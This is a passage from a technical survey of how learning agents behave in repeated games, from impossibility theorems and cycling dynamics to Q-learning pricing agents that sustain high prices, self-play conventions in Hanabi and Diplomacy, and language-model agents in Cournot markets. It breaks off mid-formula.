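Suppose B seems to be alternating, so A predicts tails and plays tails. If B is good at predicting A, B plays heads, and A's prediction is wrong. The same problem arises whenever both players choose an action for certain, because one of them would want to switch. So both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises and the other predicts the right probabilities.

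But rational players randomise only if they are exactly indifferent between their actions. Suppose the history so far leads B to predict that A will play heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if getting a coke instead of buying an ice cream matters exactly 0.873/0.127, or about 6.87, times as much to B as getting chips instead of buying a shake. Any other history also makes B indifferent for at most one such ratio. We can number the finite histories 1, 2, 3 and so on, so these ratios make up only a negligible part of the continuum of possible ratios. If B's ratio is drawn at random from that continuum, the chance that B will ever be indifferent is zero. The same is true of A, so in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

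Foster and Young's theorem extends this to players who care about the future. It covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives all actions positive probability. Before the first round, a small random amount is added to each payoff, and each player sees only their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, can have any discount factors below 1, and can use any prediction rule based on observed actions. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared error of their predicted probabilities falls to zero, which allows occasional bad predictions. If the range of the random amounts is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never settles near a Nash equilibrium.

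Patient players are harder to analyse, because they might settle into predictable patterns without randomising. Foster and Young show that if both players predict well for long enough, both expect to gain almost nothing, since either can get about zero by tossing a coin and one player's gain is the other's loss. But if one of them strongly favoured heads, the other could exploit this once, toss coins afterwards and expect a gain. Good predictions therefore require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row. They must then be indifferent between playing heads in all of those rounds and playing tails in all of them, which again has probability zero.

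A corollary covers any finite game with normally distributed amounts added to its payoffs, but it shows only that learning fails with positive probability. That probability can be very small if the added amounts are usually small, because learning may fail only when they turn the game into something like matching pennies. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, describes the general idea as an uncertainty principle for strategic interactions, since trying to learn about another player can change what that player does.

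The theorem limits what the players can predict about each other's next move, but Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still find regularities in average behaviour. Under fictitious play in matching pennies, for example, the long-run frequencies of each player's moves approach the mixed equilibrium, although neither player ever learns to predict the other.

The theorem also requires exact rationality. Players who accept a tiny loss can randomise when they are nearly indifferent. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, also by Foster and Young, studies players who form a hypothesis about the other player's strategy, play almost optimally given it, and replace it when it fails a test. Such players can be close to an equilibrium most of the time, but they keep moving away from it.

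### Rules that ignore other people's payoffs

Fictitious play and no-regret rules use a player's own payoffs but not the other players'. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such rules uncoupled and prove that no smooth uncoupled rule based only on the players' current strategies always leads to a Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium. They don't assume that the players are rational, so the obstacle is a lack of information.

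One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each action half the time. Suppose players 2 and 3 are doing this, but player 1 chooses the first action with probability 0.51. To reach the equilibrium, player 1 may have to move back to 0.5. In another game, one of player 3's payoffs is 1.04 instead of 1, and player 1's equilibrium probability is 0.51. An uncoupled rule that finds the equilibrium of that game must leave player 1 at 0.51. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so the rule must also leave player 1 at 0.51 in the original game.

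So no player corrects their own departure from equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, player 1 reacts only to player 2, player 2 to player 3, and player 3 to player 1. Hart and Mas-Colell show that the equilibrium can't be stable under this pattern of reactions.

Uncoupled rules reach Nash equilibria in some games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where each player can infer the other's payoffs from their own. In general, these rules can reach correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, that some coordination must exist either in the equilibrium or in how players reach it.

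Players can also get around the theorem by experimenting at random. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, gives a rule for players who remember the last two rounds. A player repeats an action if no one changed actions between those rounds and the player's own action was a best reply, and otherwise chooses at random. Players who follow this rule eventually reach a pure equilibrium with certainty if there is one. But this is close to trying every combination of actions. With ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, they have to hit the right combination out of 1,024 twice in a row, which typically takes about a million rounds.

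### Cycles, chaos and random games

For some games, even a process that uses everyone's payoffs can't meet a strict definition of convergence. Jason Milionis and colleagues proved this in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) with a two-player game whose equilibria form a closed ring. For example, suppose play heads for one chosen equilibrium from any starting point and stops at the first equilibrium it reaches. Play always ends at an equilibrium, but a small nudge off the ring can send it across to another part of the ring, and further nudges along the ring can bring it back to where it started. The strict definition rules out such cycles, but every continuous process that comes to rest at all of this game's equilibria allows them.

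*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) points out that this proof relies on the strictest of several definitions and on a degenerate game, and aims to extend the result to nondegenerate games. The theorem also doesn't rule out choosing one equilibrium in advance and moving directly to it, but that would require solving the selection problem first.

Ordinary learning rules can cycle in much simpler games. In matching pennies, suppose each player adjusts their probability of heads every round in the direction that raises their payoff, by a tenth of the gap between the other player's probability and one half. The two probabilities circle the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by about 0.5 per cent per round, doubling roughly every 140 rounds, until one player's probability reaches zero or one. With half the step size, the distance still grows, but four times more slowly.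 Over each circle, both players still average about half heads. Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 that learning in rock, paper, scissors can even be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths.

Suppose two players, whose payoffs are drawn independently at random, take turns switching to a best reply. With two actions each, they reach a pure equilibrium with probability 87.5 per cent and otherwise cycle forever. The probability falls to about 48 per cent with ten actions each and 23 per cent with fifty. Each new best reply is equally likely to be any of the player's actions, and play settles only if it is the action they are already using. The more actions they have tried, the more likely they are to return to an earlier one and start a cycle. Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Farmer found in 2019 that best-reply cycles predict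 when six well-known learning rules fail to converge, and that these cycles are most common in complicated, competitive games.

When there are many players, whether they reach an equilibrium depends on how they learn. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that with three or more players, apart from the smallest three-player games, no simple learning rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. But if each player switches to a best reply with some fixed probability in each round, they reach a pure equilibrium in almost every large random game that has one. About 63 per cent of large random games do. James Sanders, Farmer and Tobias Galla (2018) studied players with many actions who gradually adjust their mixed strategies. They found that the range of conditions under which learning converges shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows, which suggests that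 chaos is normal in games with many players and many actions.

### Starting points and learning speeds

When play does converge, the outcome can depend on how fast each player learns. Suppose two players use fictitious play in the stag hunt, where Stag is worthwhile if the other chooses it with probability above 0.75. Player 1 initially puts this probability at 0.9 and player 2 puts it at 0.5, so player 1 chooses Stag and player 2 chooses Hare. If both treat their initial beliefs as ten observations, player 1 switches to Hare after three rounds, and both stay at Hare. If player 1's belief instead counts as a hundred observations, it changes more slowly. With the same payoffs and initial probabilities, player 1 can then keep choosing Stag for twenty rounds. Player 2 switches to Stag after eleven, and both stay at Stag.

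If players occasionally make mistakes, their starting point may eventually stop mattering, as in the population models that select the risk-dominant equilibrium. But this can take far longer than the period any realistic forecast covers.

A player can also benefit from learning more slowly than the other. In the battle of the sexes, player 1 prefers A and keeps choosing it as long as player 2 seems at least 25 per cent likely to choose it too. Player 2 prefers B and follows the corresponding rule. Suppose each initially thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B, but player 1 gives this belief the weight of forty observations and player 2 gives it the weight of ten. Player 2 then switches to A after eleven rounds, and both choose A forever, with player 1 getting 3 per round and player 2 getting 1. A player who realises that the other is learning therefore has a reason to be stubborn,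 which fictitious play doesn't take into account.

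## What do reinforcement-learning agents settle on?

Most of the learning rules in the previous section treat a repeated game as a series of separate rounds. Regret, for example, does not account for how the other player would have responded to different behaviour. Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards, including rewards that arrive later. Two such agents could therefore learn the promises and threats behind the folk theorem, but the theorem does not determine which of its many equilibria they would reach, if any.

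Christopher Watkins introduced one of the simplest such methods, Q-learning, in 1989. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every situation s, called a state, and every action a. The entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action in that state and choosing as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it updates that one entry:

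Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how much weight the new experience gets. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with probability ε it explores by choosing at random.

A single agent that explores enough will eventually learn the best policy if its environment follows fixed rules. Two agents that learn at the same time lose this guarantee, because each is part of the other's environment and changes as it learns. Suppose an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9 estimates the value of cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation. If the other agent uses permanent retaliation, the correct value is 30. If the other agent then learns to always defect, the correct value drops to 9, and the first agent's earlier experience becomes misleading.

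### Two sellers that learn to charge more

Economists became interested in these agents because firms increasingly let software set their prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that sell similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. In every round, the firms simultaneously choose one of 15 prices. The equilibrium price of a single round is about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. A Q-learning agent with δ = 0.95 sets each firm's price. Its state is the pair of prices from the previous round, so its table has 3,375 entries, one for each combination of 225 states and 15 prices. The agents choose prices at random at first and explore less over time. A session ends when neither agent's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds, which takes at least several hundred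 thousand rounds.

The agents earned between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist would earn over competing firms, depending on the learning and exploration rates. Nobody had instructed them to collude, and they could not communicate. The share fell to 16 per cent when δ was 0.35 and was also small when the agents could not remember past prices. This fits the theory, since impatient or forgetful firms can't sustain collusion in equilibrium. The share was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

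To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for a single round and then let it return to its own strategy. The other agent cut its own price in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other agent typically cut its price to about 1.54. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut reduced the total discounted profit of the agent that made it. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish price cuts and then to forgive them.

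### Punishment or a failure to explore?

High prices can also mean that the agents haven't learned very well. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) traced them to too little exploration. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2024) studied agents that care only about the current round and so have no reason to punish anyone. These agents still charged high prices when they updated their estimates only for the prices they had charged. Their prices fell to the competitive level once they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged.

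Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in Calvano and colleagues' market, switched off learning and then tested the agents' strategies. As in the original study, a forced one-round price cut was usually unprofitable, in this case for 92 per cent of pairs. But when they forced one agent to raise its price, the other agent cut its own in 960 of the pairs. They also matched the agents with a program that charges a high price until somebody undercuts it and then competes forever. Seventy-seven per cent of the agents undercut the program within four rounds and permanently lost its cooperation.

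In about nine pairs out of ten, play returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every one of the 225 states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso infer that a return to high prices after a price cut is not evidence of a punishment scheme. They are right, but it is not evidence against one either. For example, win-stay, lose-shift is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. After a single defection, both players defect once and then cooperate again. If the payoff from mutual cooperation were 4 instead of 3, this would be a subgame-perfect equilibrium for any δ of at least 1/3. Two players using it would return to cooperation from every state, and the prospect of a round of mutual defection would still deter them from defecting.

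A stronger objection comes from calculating the best possible reply to each finished strategy. Switching to that reply would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and both agents were already playing a best reply in only one pair. But Calvano and colleagues had found equilibrium play, at least on the equilibrium path, in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test missed plans that keep undercutting, because it checked only single departures after which the agent returns to its old strategy. Different training may also explain part of the gap. When the two researchers trained five pairs until the strategies stabilised, as in the original study, the average gain was 10.4 per cent. On this evidence, the agents punish the simplest price cut but stop exploring before they find the more elaborate deviations that would raise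 their profit.

Algorithms more advanced than Q-learning may still find real collusive equilibria. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that in some runs they reach collusive prices that are mutual best responses, and do so much faster than Q-learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that under Q-learning with limited experimentation, high prices can become locked in whether or not they are consistent with equilibrium incentives.

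The timing of price updates also affects the prices agents settle on. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) studied agents without memory and found high prices when both sellers tended to update at the same moment, but rarely found them otherwise. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza had described a mechanism that could produce this result. If both agents happen to raise their prices in the same round, each records a good profit for the high price, although much of that profit is due to the other's increase.

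Prices can even fall below the competitive level, as they did under some market conditions in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), where the sellers also bid for advertising.

What the agents learn mostly doesn't carry over to a new partner. When Calvano and colleagues rematched trained agents from different sessions, the share of extra profit fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. As the agents kept learning, it recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched agents that could no longer learn. Their price index, which runs from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Each pair had developed its own convention, so one agent's strategy is little help in predicting the prices it will reach with a new partner.

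### High prices without threats

Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) that prices can be high even if both firms pursue their own profit and neither threatens the other. In their model, one firm adopts a no-regret learning rule, and the other then chooses its prices knowing this.

Suppose two firms with no costs sell to a customer who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper firm. Competition would normally push the price close to 0. Firm B draws a new price each round from a fixed distribution, chosen so that if firm A charges any price p between 0.37 and 1, A is cheaper with probability 0.37/p and therefore earns 0.37 on average. If B adjusts the distribution slightly so that A earns more at higher prices, A will end up charging almost 1 if it follows a no-regret rule. B is then cheaper about 63 per cent of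 the time and also earns about 0.37 on average. Together the firms earn about 74 per cent of what a monopolist would, even though B never reacts to A's prices.

The result holds for any no-regret rule and for any pricing policy that earns the second firm at least as much as this random pricing. A regulator therefore could not prevent high prices by banning algorithms from retaliating. Other restrictions on learning might work better. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) argues that agents can't collude if they avoid dominated choices.

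### Where do agents spend their time?

Agents that never stop exploring never settle permanently, but we can ask where they spend most of their time. The population models of rare mistakes gave the answer for the stag hunt. An outcome is called stochastically stable if its share of the time does not shrink to zero as mistakes become vanishingly rare. Wicks (2012), in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions*, gave an exact method for finding these outcomes and applied it to simple learning rules in repeated games.

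Researchers later applied this idea to Q-learners without memory in the prisoner's dilemma, with conflicting results. Arthur Dolgopolov found in 2024 that whether the agents cooperate depends on how the learning rate compares with the payoffs. That same year, Zhang Xu and Wei Zhao found that only strict equilibria are stochastically stable in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. They attributed collusion in simulations to insufficient learning. The prediction seems to depend on details of the learning rule, as one would expect from Bergin and Lipman's theorem about mistake rates.

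*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studies agents with a memory of one round and a constant exploration rate. It compares constant defection with win-stay, lose-shift by how easily random fluctuations could reverse an agent's ranking of its two actions. Suppose again that mutual cooperation gives each agent 4. Under constant defection, an agent that cooperates once loses 1. Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent that defects gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round, for a net loss of 3δ − 1. If δ is above 2/3, the second loss is larger, so cooperation should be more common than defection. As in risk dominance, the prediction comes from comparing the losses from leaving each equilibrium.

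Exploration makes cooperation harder to sustain. In Meylahn and Schäfer's formula, the threshold for δ in this example rises from 0.67 without exploration to about 0.85 if the agents explore 10 per cent of the time, and at 20 per cent no δ is high enough. They tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, running ten simulations of 200 million rounds for each. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a standard accuracy measure, on which always giving the same answer would score at most 0.5. But they tested only learning and exploration rates of at least 0.1. At lower rates, the agents' starting estimates could still affect the outcome after 200 million rounds, so a forecast would need to account for those estimates.

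Quentin Bertrand, Juan Duque and colleagues proved in 2025 that Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. Their proof assumes self-play in which both players share one table of value estimates. If the agents begin by defecting but have an optimistic initial estimate for cooperating, their estimate for defecting falls as they earn 1 per round, until it drops below the estimate for cooperating. Because they share a table, they both switch in the same round and receive the payoff from mutual cooperation. Two agents with separate tables might switch at different times, and the first to cooperate would get 0.

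*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies learners that test their beliefs about each other, replace the ones that fail, and sometimes explore even when a belief passes. The more a player expects to earn, the less it explores. For example, if a player that expects v per round explores with probability 0.1ᵛ, the probability in the stag hunt is one in a million at joint Stag and one in a thousand at joint Hare. In the population models, leaving Hare takes more simultaneous mistakes than leaving Stag. That difference doesn't matter here, because one exploring player can be enough to unsettle everyone's beliefs. Because the players explore less at Stag, they spend almost all their time there.

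In general, these learners end up in approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player as much as possible. Wang and Wu prove that firms choosing how much to produce always end up colluding if they learn in this way, are patient, remember enough and observe each other accurately. The proof doesn't apply to Q-learning, but it shows that the way agents explore can determine which equilibrium lasts.

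### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing patterns. Profit margins rose at stations that had competitors nearby but not at those without. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. An earlier version of the study estimated that when both stations in a two-station market adopted it, margins rose by 28 per cent, but the increase began only about a year later.

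If the software only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors. The delay suggests that the algorithms needed time to learn to avoid competing. But Assad and colleagues couldn't observe the algorithms, so they couldn't tell whether the algorithms punished price cuts or even whether they were learning from live sales. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that Q-learning is too slow for real-time use in actual markets, so the algorithms were probably not ordinary Q-learners. The study supports the concern that algorithms produce high prices more than it supports any particular account of how they do so.

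### Why selection hardly matters in chess and poker

Reinforcement learning has had its greatest successes in two-player zero-sum games. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and in 2017 Libratus, which also relied on self-play, beat leading professionals at two-player poker. These systems did not need to know which equilibrium their opponents were playing, because in such games every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, and two players' strategies form an equilibrium even if each comes from a different one.

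To see why, let u be player 1's payoff and suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Since x is a best reply to y, u(x, y) is at least u(x′, y). Since player 2 wants u to be low and y′ is a best reply to x′, u(x′, y) is at least u(x′, y′). So u(x, y) is at least u(x′, y′). Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality, so all these payoffs are equal. If player 1 uses x′ while player 2 uses y, both are therefore still playing best replies. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a player can end up with 0 if the two players follow different equilibria.

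A system that plays a zero-sum game still has to get close to an equilibrium, and playing well against copies of itself doesn't guarantee that it will. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained programs to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go system, in more than 97 per cent of games. The programs were weak at Go in general but exploited situations that KataGo handled badly.

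Calvano and colleagues contrast board games with pricing. What a system learns about a board game in training remains useful against a new opponent, but in pricing, different sets of players may learn to coordinate in different ways.

### Conventions in Hanabi and Diplomacy

In the card game Hanabi, players work together for a shared score of up to 25. They see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a few simple hints, so experienced players agree on extra meanings for these hints. A hint about a card's colour might mean "play this card". Many such conventions work equally well, as long as everyone uses the same one.

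In 2020, Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer, Alex Peysakhovich and Jakob Foerster showed that agents from a leading training method scored about 24 points with the partners they had trained with (self-play), but only about 2.5 with partners from separate runs of the same method (cross-play). Each run had reached a high-scoring equilibrium, but these equilibria were incompatible with one another.

Their solution, called other-play, trains agents to do well even if their partner has relabelled interchangeable parts of the game, such as the colours in Hanabi. Suppose two strangers must each choose one of ten levers and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so agents from separate runs match about one time in nine. Under other-play, an agent can't rely on any distinction between those nine, so it chooses the tenth and gets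 0.9 every time. In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score to about 15, and to about 22 when combined with another training technique. The method works when the symmetries of a game leave one sensible choice, but it can't determine which side of the road two drivers should use.

Later methods raised cross-play scores in Hanabi further. Researchers have since varied the training environment as well. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues trained agents in self-play on many different cooperative tasks and found that the agents coordinated better with unfamiliar partners, including people, on tasks they hadn't seen.

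If people already have a convention, an agent can learn it from data. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move armies at the same time and need to cooperate to do well. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin, David Wu, Adam Lerer and Noam Brown trained an agent entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player, zero-sum version of the game. In the seven-player game, its strategy was incompatible with those of agents trained on human games. The researchers took this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has multiple equilibria.

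In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues trained new agents to maximise their payoff while staying close to human play. An agent of this kind chooses action a with probability proportional to

τ(a) exp(u(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is how often people choose the action, u(a) is its expected payoff and λ sets how closely the agent imitates people. This is quantal response with human behaviour as the starting point instead of random choice. Two of these agents played 200 games against 62 people. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

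Human data can select an equilibrium in the example of two drivers on a narrow road. Suppose 95 per cent of people keep left, and each driver gets 1 for passing safely and 0 otherwise. When λ = 1, the formula has only one equilibrium, in which both drivers keep left about 98 per cent of the time. When λ = 0.1, payoffs matter more than human habits, and there is a second equilibrium in which both drivers almost always keep right. Training must therefore give the human data enough weight to rule out the wrong convention. Cicero, a Diplomacy system that Meta released in the same year, combined this approach with a language model so that it could negotiate. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who played more than one game in an online league.

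### Learners that shape their partners

The agents described so far treat their partner's strategy as fixed when they update their own. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an alternative called learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two agents' strategies, an ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

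V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change it expects the other agent to make in its next learning step. This change depends on θ₁, so the agent can take into account what it is teaching its partner.

Agents that account for how their partners learn, as LOLA agents do, can reach a different equilibrium from ordinary learners. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners often end up defecting, because defection is the best reply to a partner that defects. An agent that uses tit-for-tat gives a patient partner a reason to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents learned to cooperate by reciprocating, while ordinary learners in the same game learned to defect.

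Agents that can shape a partner's behavior can also reach an unequal equilibrium. As an earlier section showed, a patient player does better by accepting exploitation every second round than by facing permanent defection. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues trained agents to influence a partner throughout its learning, and these agents learned to exploit ordinary learners in a similar way.

Two papers from 2025 extended the approach. Juan Duque and colleagues introduced advantage alignment, a simpler method that sustained cooperation in more complex environments. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues trained agents in a population that included ordinary learners and agents that took their partners' learning into account. The learning-aware agents first learned to exploit the ordinary learners. When two agents that had learned this met, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

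## What do language-model agents do over many rounds?

The agents in the previous section learned by changing tables or network weights over thousands or millions of rounds. Large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, usually play with fixed weights. In each round, the agent receives a prompt containing the rules and the history of play, and writes its next choice. It can learn about its partner only from that history. It also starts with tendencies from its training text, which probably includes many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma.

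### A proof that play converges

Kang makes the strongest claim that language-model agents reach equilibrium, extending Kalai and Lehrer's theory of Bayesian players. Those players always choose a best reply to their beliefs as a whole. Because language models choose with some randomness, Kang makes the weaker assumption that an agent assigns probabilities to a finite set of strategies its opponent might be using. The agent draws one strategy with those probabilities, plays a best reply to it, and updates the probabilities after each round.

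Acting on a single guess has a cost. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent gives strategy k a probability of pₖ, its average payoff falls short of the best it could expect by at most

D = 1 − Σ pₖ²,

which is the probability that two independent draws from its beliefs would differ. An agent that gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 has D = 0.18. At 0.99 and 0.01, D is about 0.02. As experience rules out the wrong strategies, the agent comes close to a best reply. Kang proves that if every player behaves like this and carries out the plans it selects, play eventually resembles a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game.

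The proof leaves out games, such as matching pennies, in which Norman found optimal play hard to learn. It also assumes that the menu contains the opponent's true strategy, and that play eventually rules out every strategy on the menu that would change the agent's decision problem. Including the true strategy is a strong assumption if the opponent is the same kind of agent, because its strategy is then to draw from its own beliefs and reply to the draw, which is not on any menu of simple rules like tit-for-tat. Kang points out that even a learning opponent follows one fixed rule that maps histories to actions. But that rule still has to be on the menu, and Nachbar showed how hard this is to guarantee when both players optimise.

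The theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes or which equilibrium the agents approach. The equilibrium depends on the beliefs they start with.

### Reaching some equilibrium

Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from 2026, by having two copies play each other. Three of the five games were the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes and a game in which two sellers can take turns running promotions. In a fourth, a helper supports someone who would rather not work, and in the fifth, a buyer deals with a seller who can cut quality. Each run had 200 guaranteed rounds and then a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round. Kang ran each game 20 times with each method and scored rounds 190 to 200.

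In the simplest method, the model chose its next action with its built-in reasoning switched off. In another, it first predicted the opponent's next action. In the planning method, the model picked the opponent's likely strategy from a list. The method then simulated possible replies and used the one with the highest total payoff.

One score counted a round as a success if the outcome belonged either to a single-round equilibrium or to a particular cooperative path. For the other, the prompt described that cooperative path and told the agent to expect its opponent to follow it, and only outcomes on the path counted. The table gives the range of scores across the five games:

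| | Any listed equilibrium, payoffs known | Named path, payoffs known | Any listed equilibrium, payoffs unknown | Named path, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct choice** | 0–100% | 0% | 69–100% | 0–10% |
| **Predict first** | 100% | 0% | 60–100% | 0–15% |
| **Planning** | 100% | 99.5–100% | 90.5–100% | 72.7–79.1% |

In the first column, direct choice scored 100 per cent in every game except the buyer-seller game, where it scored 0. But this is an easy test. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection and mutual cooperation both count as successes, so two agents that tossed coins would score 50 per cent. The same is true of three of the other games.

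A forecast that the agents will reach an equilibrium is correct whether they cooperate for 200 rounds or defect for 200 rounds, so we would learn little about what they do even if such forecasts were always correct. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players could also sustain an equilibrium in which one exploits the other every fourth round.

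The second column shows that the planning method can follow a demanding equilibrium path when the prompt suggests it. Kang describes this as a test of whether agents can carry out a cooperative plan once they have favourable beliefs about each other. The test doesn't show which equilibrium they would have chosen without the suggestion. The planning procedure around the model also contributed to the result. Kang switched off the model's own reasoning in the direct method, so we can't tell how well that method would have done with reasoning on.

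In the last two columns, the agents didn't know the payoffs and had to learn them from noisy observations of their own results, which is closer to a real market. Under these conditions, the planning method stayed on the named path in about three quarters of rounds.

### Firms that hold back output

Several other studies find that language models cooperate when the researchers expected them to play the Nash equilibrium. The researchers usually mean the equilibrium of a single round, but cooperation may also be an equilibrium in a game with no known last round.

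Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had GPT-4 run a firm in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. They gave it past results but not the formula behind them. Against a program that always produced the equilibrium quantity, GPT-4 settled on the equilibrium in all three runs, after 30 periods on average. It also did so against a program that always chose the best reply to the previous period. An agent facing the first program only has to find its most profitable quantity by trial and error, without predicting what anyone else will do.

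In nine runs of 300 periods, two GPT-4 agents kept output below the equilibrium level, and average prices over the last 50 periods were between 10 and more than 80 per cent above the equilibrium price. The agents also chose how much to invest in cutting their firms' costs, and those choices stayed fairly close to the optimum.

Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the agents deliberately held back output. They argue that GPT-4 had found the equilibrium against other opponents, and that two simulated players, each best-replying to the other, would have reached it in about three steps from any point in the runs. But the simulated players knew the profit formula, and GPT-4 did not. A more informative test would be to force one agent to raise its output and see whether the other punishes it, as Calvano and colleagues did with price cuts.

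In a market with five firms of different sizes, the four larger firms produced less than the equilibrium quantity and the smallest produced more. Prices were 12 to 32 per cent above equilibrium. When best-reply programs replaced the two largest firms, prices fell close to the equilibrium level. The same model can therefore lead to high or competitive prices, depending on how the other firms in the market behave.

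*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tests Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simpler Cournot game. A firm that produces x earns x(15 − X), where X is the two firms' total output. In the single-round equilibrium, each firm produces 5 and earns 25. If both produce 3.75, each earns about 28.1, but either could then earn 31.6 by raising only its own output to 5.625.

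In the run they describe in detail, both agents started by producing 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, which lowered its own profit to 24 and raised its partner's to 30. The partner followed, and by round five both produced 3.75. When the experimenters made the partner produce 5.625, the other agent raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 once the partner had cut back to 2.5.

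These runs lasted only ten rounds. Since the single-round game has one equilibrium, backward induction predicts that both firms produce 5 in every round. Instead, the agents held back output almost to the end, much like Selten's experienced human subjects. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round nine, and in round ten an agent chose 5.25, the best reply to 4.5.

The agents' play depended heavily on the prompt. Agents instructed to maximise only their current-round profit moved to the single-round equilibrium. Agents instructed to seek the highest total over all rounds changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they had started. When the prompt didn't include how long the game would last, their play was unstable.

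In a second game, agents bid for shares of a resource, and the prompt gave them much more guidance. It explained that everyone would gain if all bids fell together, and advised the agents to match low bids and punish high ones. Suppose the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two bidders. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and earns a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9, though a player facing a bid of 0.1 could earn about 1.2 by bidding 0.35. The agents lowered their bids and approached the best joint result, but the prompt had given them that goal, as in Kang's named-path test.

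With more than two agents, cooperation failed when each could see only the total of everyone's actions. There is a good reason for this, since an agent that sees only the total can't tell which partner to punish. Yao and colleagues nevertheless call the failure not entirely rational, because the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own profit. Not knowing whom to punish doesn't explain why the agents then played erratically.

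Yao and colleagues model the agents as maximising

πᵢ + θ Σ πⱼ − (γ/2) Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

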